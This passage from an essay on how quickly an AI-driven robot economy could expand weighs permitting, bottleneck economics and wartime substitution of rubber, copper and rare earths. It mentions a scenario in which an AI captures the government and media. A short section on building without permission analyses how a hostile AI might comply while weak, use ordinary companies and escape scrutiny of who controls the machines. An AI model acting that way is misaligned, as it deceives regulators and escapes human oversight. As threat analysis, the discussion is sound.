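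The power line figures fit this view. The Chinese state owns urban land and can take rural land with little resistance from courts. But Chinese officials sometimes give way. After street protests in 2007, they moved a planned chemical plant out of Xiamen, and in 2016 Lianyungang suspended plans for a nuclear fuel plant. Quick permission also makes it easier to build the wrong thing. The Saudi state fully supported The Line, a planned desert city, then cut it back heavily because of its cost.

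Democracies can also act quickly when they feel threatened. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Germany passed a law in May 2022 that exempted some gas terminals from environmental assessment, and the first one opened at Wilhelmshaven that December. It used a chartered ship and an existing jetty, so a terminal built from nothing would have taken longer. In 2025, the US Interior Department set a 14-day limit for some reviews under a declared energy emergency. It approved the reopening of Velvet-Wood, an old uranium mine in Utah, in 11 days, though the project would disturb only three acres of new ground.

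Even with emergency powers, a shortage of materials can delay a project. In 1941 American officials wanted a pipeline to carry oil from Texas to the east coast, safe from German submarines, and Congress gave pipeline builders the power to take land. But the boards that rationed steel rejected the project more than once and approved it only in June 1942. Crews then built about 2,000 km of pipeline in roughly a year.

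A special economic zone is a more lasting way to suspend rules. Governments set aside an area with its own taxes, customs and permits, as China did in Shenzhen in 1980. The UN's trade and development agency counted nearly 5,400 zones in 2019. Shenzhen became a huge industrial city, but a 2017 World Bank study found that most zones grew no faster than their countries as a whole. Lighter rules help little without good ports, power and investors. A robot economy would bring its own investors and labour, so it might benefit more than most from lighter rules.

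The robot zones in AI 2027 remove the need to apply for a permit for each plant, but only until the land runs out. A zone with room for 100 times as many factories as it started with would fill up in under seven doublings. In one of the scenario's two endings, the robots have filled the original zones, newer ones and large parts of the ocean by early 2030, and need land where people live. The AI gets permission easily because it has captured the government and the media by then.

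### Whether institutions would set the pace

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect institutions to slow AI much more than Binder does. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change the economy over decades, because people and organisations take time to adapt and society demands more caution where mistakes have serious consequences. They compare AI with electricity, noting that factories gained little from electric motors for nearly forty years, until owners redesigned their buildings and working methods around them.

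Part of this disagreement comes from Narayanan and Kapoor's doubt that AI will soon replace people across the economy. The comparison with electricity is also weaker for a robot buildout, because a new factory designed for robots has no old layout or staff to reorganise. Binder compares AI workers to newly arrived skilled labourers, whom employers can use at once. He adds that a few years of slow adoption hardly matter when nobody knows whether AGI will come in 2030 or 2050.

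That reply works for a one-time delay, but every new plant needs permits. If each generation of mines needs a new public decision, institutions affect every doubling, not just when growth starts. Forethought's summary of an interview with Binder describes roughly annual doubling as possible even under heavy regulation. His input-output tables include what American companies spend on lawyers, filters and inspections, but not the time they wait for permits.

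Davidson and Hadshar's view of the early period is closer to the sceptics'. In the first phase of the industrial explosion they describe, AI directs human workers. This needs no new robots and could in principle spread quickly, but Forethought's version of the note adds that the actual speed will depend on regulation and on how well people adapt.

Events in the United States in 2026 support parts of both views. Pressure for more electricity helped to produce the largest change to federal permitting in decades, but the same data centre boom also led voters to ban new data centres. How quickly governments would relax the rules after AGI probably depends on why people wanted the factories. A government that feared a rival's robot army could invoke emergency powers within weeks. Without such a threat, voters who already had plenty might see little reason to accept a smelter nearby.

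### Building without permission

An AI that ignored the law would avoid permits but still need sites and supplies, and power plants are hard to hide. A solar farm supplying an average of one gigawatt covers about 25 square kilometres and is easy to see in commercial satellite images. Fuel-burning plants give off heat, which allowed campaigners with an airborne thermal camera to count the gas turbines that xAI was running in Memphis without permits.

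Illegal industry can still grow large where the state is weak. Gold miners in the Amazon have cleared huge areas of forest despite police raids. But they use simple pumps and diggers, and they sell a metal that is easy to smuggle. A robot factory needs advanced chips, precision gearboxes and large transformers, which come from a limited number of companies with long order backlogs. Those companies would notice a large unknown customer, and governments could order them to stop selling.

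An AI with hostile plans would therefore have good reason to obey the rules while it was weak. It could work through ordinary companies, pay its neighbours well and submit strong permit applications. Permit officials check what a factory would emit and how much water it would use, but they rarely ask who or what will control the machines.

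## Whether one scarce input sets the pace for all

Most of the limits on mines, refineries, grids and chip factories look mild when measured one at a time. A more general objection is that adding up their costs misses the danger, because an economy can grow no faster than its slowest-growing essential input, however cheap everything else becomes. If every machine needs copper, for example, an economy with a hundred times the steel and no more copper can't build a hundred times the machines.

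Computer engineers know a version of this as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967. If a fraction p of a job runs s times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If part of a program takes nine-tenths of the running time, making that part 100 times faster makes the whole program only about nine times faster. Even if that part took no time, the program would run only ten times faster.

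A reader of Davidson and Hadshar's note on the industrial explosion applied the law to robots. Robot factories need energy and raw materials, the reader wrote, and the prices of both would soar as soon as demand jumped. Cheap robot labour would make land and capital more expensive, because labour is of little use without them. Labour was also the cheap input in Europe for most of the past thousand years.

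### The weak-link formula

Economists express the same idea with a formula that allows for some substitution. For two inputs, it is

Y = (a·M^r + b·S^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

Here Y is output, M is an input that machines can multiply, and S is a scarce input. M and S both start at 1, and a and b are their initial shares of total cost. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily buyers replace one input with the other. If σ is 0.5, a 10% rise in the relative price of copper makes buyers use about 5% less copper relative to everything else. If σ is 0, the inputs must be used in fixed proportions. If σ is below 1, no amount of one input can make up for having none of the other.

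The table shows how many times larger output becomes if M grows a hundredfold and S stays fixed.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Scarce input is half of initial cost | Scarce input is 5% of initial cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed recipe) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 17 |
| 1 | 10 | 79 |
| 2 | 30 | 91 |

An input that makes up only 5% of costs can still hold back nearly everything if substitution is hard enough. With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, the scarce input's price rises about 280-fold and its share of costs grows from 5% to 84%. It is therefore right to expect soaring prices for any input whose supply really is fixed.

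Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use a σ of 0.3 and call the scarce inputs weak links. Their best example is computers. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as one did in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen since 2000, from about 4.3% to 3%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, companies would have spent a growing share of their money on it.

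By their formula, unlimited free software would raise US output by less than 1%. Unlimited free cognitive work of every kind, which they put at a third of the economy, would raise output by just under a fifth. If automation follows its historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. Jones (2026) concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth won't speed up much until machines take over the vast majority of weak links.

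But the weak links in this model are jobs that people still do, so assuming AGI removes them. Once machines do every job, growth in the model explodes, and in the faster of the two main scenarios income becomes infinite around 2060. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) disagrees with Jones mainly about timing, expecting growth of at least 30% a year by 2040 where Jones's fastest case reaches 13%. Neither forecast contains much about ore or lithography machines. The formula applies to them too, but using 0.3 for them would be unjustified, because that figure comes from studies of how companies substitute machinery for workers.

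How much a bottleneck limits growth depends largely on whether the resources that automation frees can move to it. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, consider an economy in which a tenth of tasks resist automation and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5. If all the resources that used to do the other nine-tenths move to the remaining tasks, output rises 100-fold. If none can move, the same formula gives only a tenfold rise. A robot economy short of smelters can assign more robots to build them, but more robots can't make a deposit richer and may not open a half-built mine any sooner.

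### Replies that depend on building more

Davidson replied to the reader that the estimate of a one-year doubling already covers materials, since mining is one way physical capital creates value. Raw materials would get more expensive as deposits ran down, but miners would find new deposits and engineers would learn to use less material, as they have before. Davidson asked why scarcity should be expected to outweigh these responses more often than it has in the past.

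This defence works better for Binder's input-output calculation than for Davidson's own, which counts factories' equipment but not their suppliers'. The appeal to history also has a weakness. World output has usually grown by 3% or 4% a year, so miners and engineers have had about twenty years to respond to each doubling, but in a robot economy they would have only one or two.

The reader objected that new mines take far longer than that to open. Davidson answered that a three-year construction period doesn't force a three-year doubling time. Robots could double every year while builders opened eight times as many mines in each three-year cycle as in the one before. That is correct once the cycle is running, but during the first three years the robots have to use metal from existing mines. If robot industry started with 5% of the world's metal, it would need 40% by the end of the third year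 and could outbid other buyers for it. If it started with 20%, it would need 160%, so outbidding other buyers wouldn't be enough.

Binder's argument relies on mining being only about 1% of output. If mining took ten times as many resources, the economy would have about 9% less for everything else. This is a good answer to concerns about poorer ore or deeper pits, where more equipment does bring up more metal. It is a weaker answer if costs can rise without limit. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader estimated that extracting gold and silver from common rock at today's rate of production would cost more than the output of the entire economy. Electronics makers would use less gold long before costs rose that far, but they could not have predicted the increase from today's small spending on gold.

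As with lithography machines, an input's share of costs does not indicate how much it will limit growth if nobody can expand its supply in time. Another reader suggested that chips might become the bottleneck after the fourth doubling, if not the first, and the formula suggests that this guess is reasonable. Suppose an input accounts for 1% of costs and its supply grows by 25% a year, roughly the pace ASML plans for its most advanced lithography machines, while all other inputs grow at Binder's rate of 0.59. With σ at 0.3, the slow input accounts for half of all costs after a little over five years, when output has doubled about four times. With σ at 0.5, this takes more than twelve years. Growth then falls towards 25% a year, at which output doubles about every three years.

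One slow input can eventually set the pace for everything, but a small one takes years to do so. In that time, engineers can look for a replacement and manufacturers can expand supply faster than they had planned.

Erdil and Besiroglu also consider inputs that investment can't multiply. Based on past accelerations, they estimate a roughly 40% chance that a new bottleneck appears before growth speeds up tenfold. They lower that estimate after looking at particular inputs, including land, and think such a bottleneck is unlikely to keep growth below 30% a year. Cities and other built-up areas cover only about 1.5% of habitable land, though that doesn't show how quickly anyone could build on the rest.

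### How America replaced its rubber

By April 1942, Japan had cut off 97% of the United States' natural rubber supply, according to *The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II* (Field, 2023). The country had used 781,000 long tons in 1941 (a long ton is slightly more than a tonne) and had 634,000 in stock, which would last less than ten months at that rate. Seventy per cent of rubber went into tyres, for which no other material would do.

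The replacement was a synthetic rubber called GR-S, made by combining styrene with butadiene, a gas. Factories already sold styrene, but butadiene had no other commercial use, so there were no existing supplies to divert.

German companies already made the same rubber, so the chemistry was known. In January 1939 Standard Oil of New Jersey, which had a patent agreement with the German firm IG Farben, began urging the government to support an American industry. In September 1940 officials warned President Roosevelt that plants would take 18 months to build, but the official who controlled the money doubted they were needed and cancelled the programme in February 1941. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December, nobody had started building a butadiene plant.

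Construction went quickly once it began. Builders started the first unit for making butadiene from alcohol in April 1942, and it began production in January 1943, according to the West Virginia Encyclopedia. ICIS's *History of the synthetic rubber industry* (2008) puts GR-S output at 3,271 long tons by mid-1942 and 756,000 by 1945, nearly as much as the natural rubber the country used in 1941. Replacing the lost supply therefore took about three years, and by then the war was almost over.

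The plants that used unfamiliar methods were the slowest. Standard Oil's plan relied on making butadiene from petroleum by processes that nobody had tested on a large scale. The three largest petroleum plants opened only in 1944 and ran below their rated capacity, while the three big plants that made butadiene from alcohol opened in 1943 and ran well above theirs. By June 1944 the alcohol plants had made three-quarters of the country's butadiene, although the original plan had left them out.

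Synthetic rubber was worse than natural rubber for most purposes. Manufacturers had to blend the two for nearly every product, and the blends took more time and labour to mill. GR-S sold for 36 cents a pound during the war, according to Time's *Toward a Triumph*, while natural rubber had averaged closer to 10 cents in peacetime. But Time's *Post-Baruch Report* describes about a dozen synthetics that were each better than natural rubber in at least one way.

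The government also made drivers use less rubber. In September 1942 the Rubber Survey Committee recommended petrol rationing and a national speed limit of 35 miles an hour, and both were in force by December. Field cites a study in which tyres lasted four times as long at 35 miles an hour as at 65.

Money could not speed up one of the alternatives, guayule. This desert shrub contains rubber almost as good as the tropical kind, and it supplied 19% of the rubber Americans used in 1910. In March 1942 Congress paid for a large planting programme, but guayule takes four years to mature. Farmers ploughed most of the crop under before it yielded much rubber.

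The rubber shortage did not set the pace for the whole war economy. Military production kept rising until the end of 1943, the year the country imported the least rubber. But Field argues that delays to the butadiene plants made the Allies' original plan to invade France in 1943 nearly impossible. Stocks of natural rubber were down to 94,000 long tons by the end of 1944, and the country would have run out if the war had lasted into 1946.

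### Silver for copper, and Japan's rare earths

Copper was scarce in 1942, and the Manhattan Project, the programme to build an atomic bomb, needed thousands of tons of it for the electromagnets that would separate uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. In August the Army asked the Treasury to lend it silver instead. According to Reed's *Bullion to B-fields*, contractors melted more than 14,000 tons of silver between October 1942 and September 1944 and cast it into coils and heavy conductors.

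The first castings came about two months after the request. Builders did not break ground at Oak Ridge until February 1943, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, so the switch to silver probably caused no delay. It did not reduce performance either, because silver conducts electricity slightly better than copper, as engineers had long known. Inside Science's *Silver Crucial For WWII Bomb* (2010) reports that only about 0.04% of the silver lent by the Treasury was missing when officials returned the last bars in 1970.

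The silver was available so quickly because it was lying unused in a vault. The government planned to lend war plants more than 40,000 tons, including at least 14,000 for electrical conductors at the aluminium company Alcoa, according to Time's *Silver in Uniform*. The whole planned loan equals only about fourteen hours of copper mining at today's rate. A robot economy could also use idle stocks for a few urgent projects, but to replace copper generally it would need aluminium, which smelters can make in bulk.

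Japan's rare-earth shortage was much shorter. In September 2010 Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler that had collided with Japanese coast guard ships near islands both countries claim. Chinese shipments of rare earths to Japan then largely stopped for about two months, though China denied ordering an embargo. China had already cut its export quotas sharply that year. The price of dysprosium rose about tenfold by the summer of 2011, then lost most of that gain by 2013.

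Manufacturers responded fastest by using less rare earth material. Glassmakers recycled their polishing powder, and magnet makers coated finished magnets with dysprosium instead of mixing it through the whole alloy, a method that Japanese researchers had published in the mid-2000s. New supply took longer. In 2011 Japan financed the Australian company Lynas, whose refinery in Malaysia began production about two years later.

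Replacing dysprosium completely in a demanding product took the longest. In 2016 Honda introduced a hybrid car whose drive motor used neodymium magnets with no dysprosium or terbium. Daido Steel made the magnets by pressing and deforming hot alloy, and Honda had to redesign the rotor around them. The car came six years after the shortage, even though the basic method for making the magnets dated from the 1980s. Honda was under much less pressure than wartime America, since prices had fallen and it could still buy ordinary magnets, so a determined buyer could probably have moved faster.

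### What faster research would add

In all three cases people already had the basic knowledge when the shortage began. The delay came from building plants, getting them to work and redesigning products, which suggests that even clever AI would not remove shortages at once. But the cases also suggest that many shortages could be solved by reviving an old method, and an AI that had read every patent and trade journal would be good at identifying which one.

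AI would also do research where it was most needed. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, criticises Jones and Tonetti for assuming that new ideas improve all tasks through one common stock of knowledge. In practice, a soaring price would draw researchers to the scarce input. Millions of AI researchers could start work on it the same day, or before the shortage arrived if they saw it coming.

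Amdahl's law also applies to their work. Suppose that replacing a material takes six months of research, a year of physical trials and a year to build the plant. Making the research ten times faster shortens the total from 30 months to just under 25. Infinitely fast research would save only another few weeks. To shorten the total much further, AI would have to speed up the trials and the construction.

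AGI could greatly shorten some trials. Good simulations would rule out most candidates before anyone made a sample, and robots could test the rest in parallel. Engineers can also age materials faster by running them hotter than normal, but a test at 200 °C may cause failures that would never happen at 120 °C, or miss others that take years to appear. A reaction that works in a flask can also clog pipes or wear out a catalyst in a full-sized reactor, and engineers often discover this only by running the reactor.

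Builders can overlap the steps by starting construction before the trials end, as the Americans did with butadiene, but the process may then fail and leave the plant idle. Building several kinds of plant at once reduces that risk. If each of three processes has a 60% chance of working on time, and their failures are unrelated, the chance that at least one works is 94%.

Binder's point about small cost shares is more useful as a case for spare capacity and stockpiles than as an answer to the weak-link argument. If an input accounts for 1% of costs, building three times the necessary capacity adds only about 2% to total costs, and so does storing two extra years' supply. An economy could afford to do this for dozens of materials, but it would have to pay before the shortage began. Field calculates that another 1.34 million long tons of natural rubber, bought while ships could still reach Singapore,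 would have replaced everything the synthetic rubber plants made during the war.
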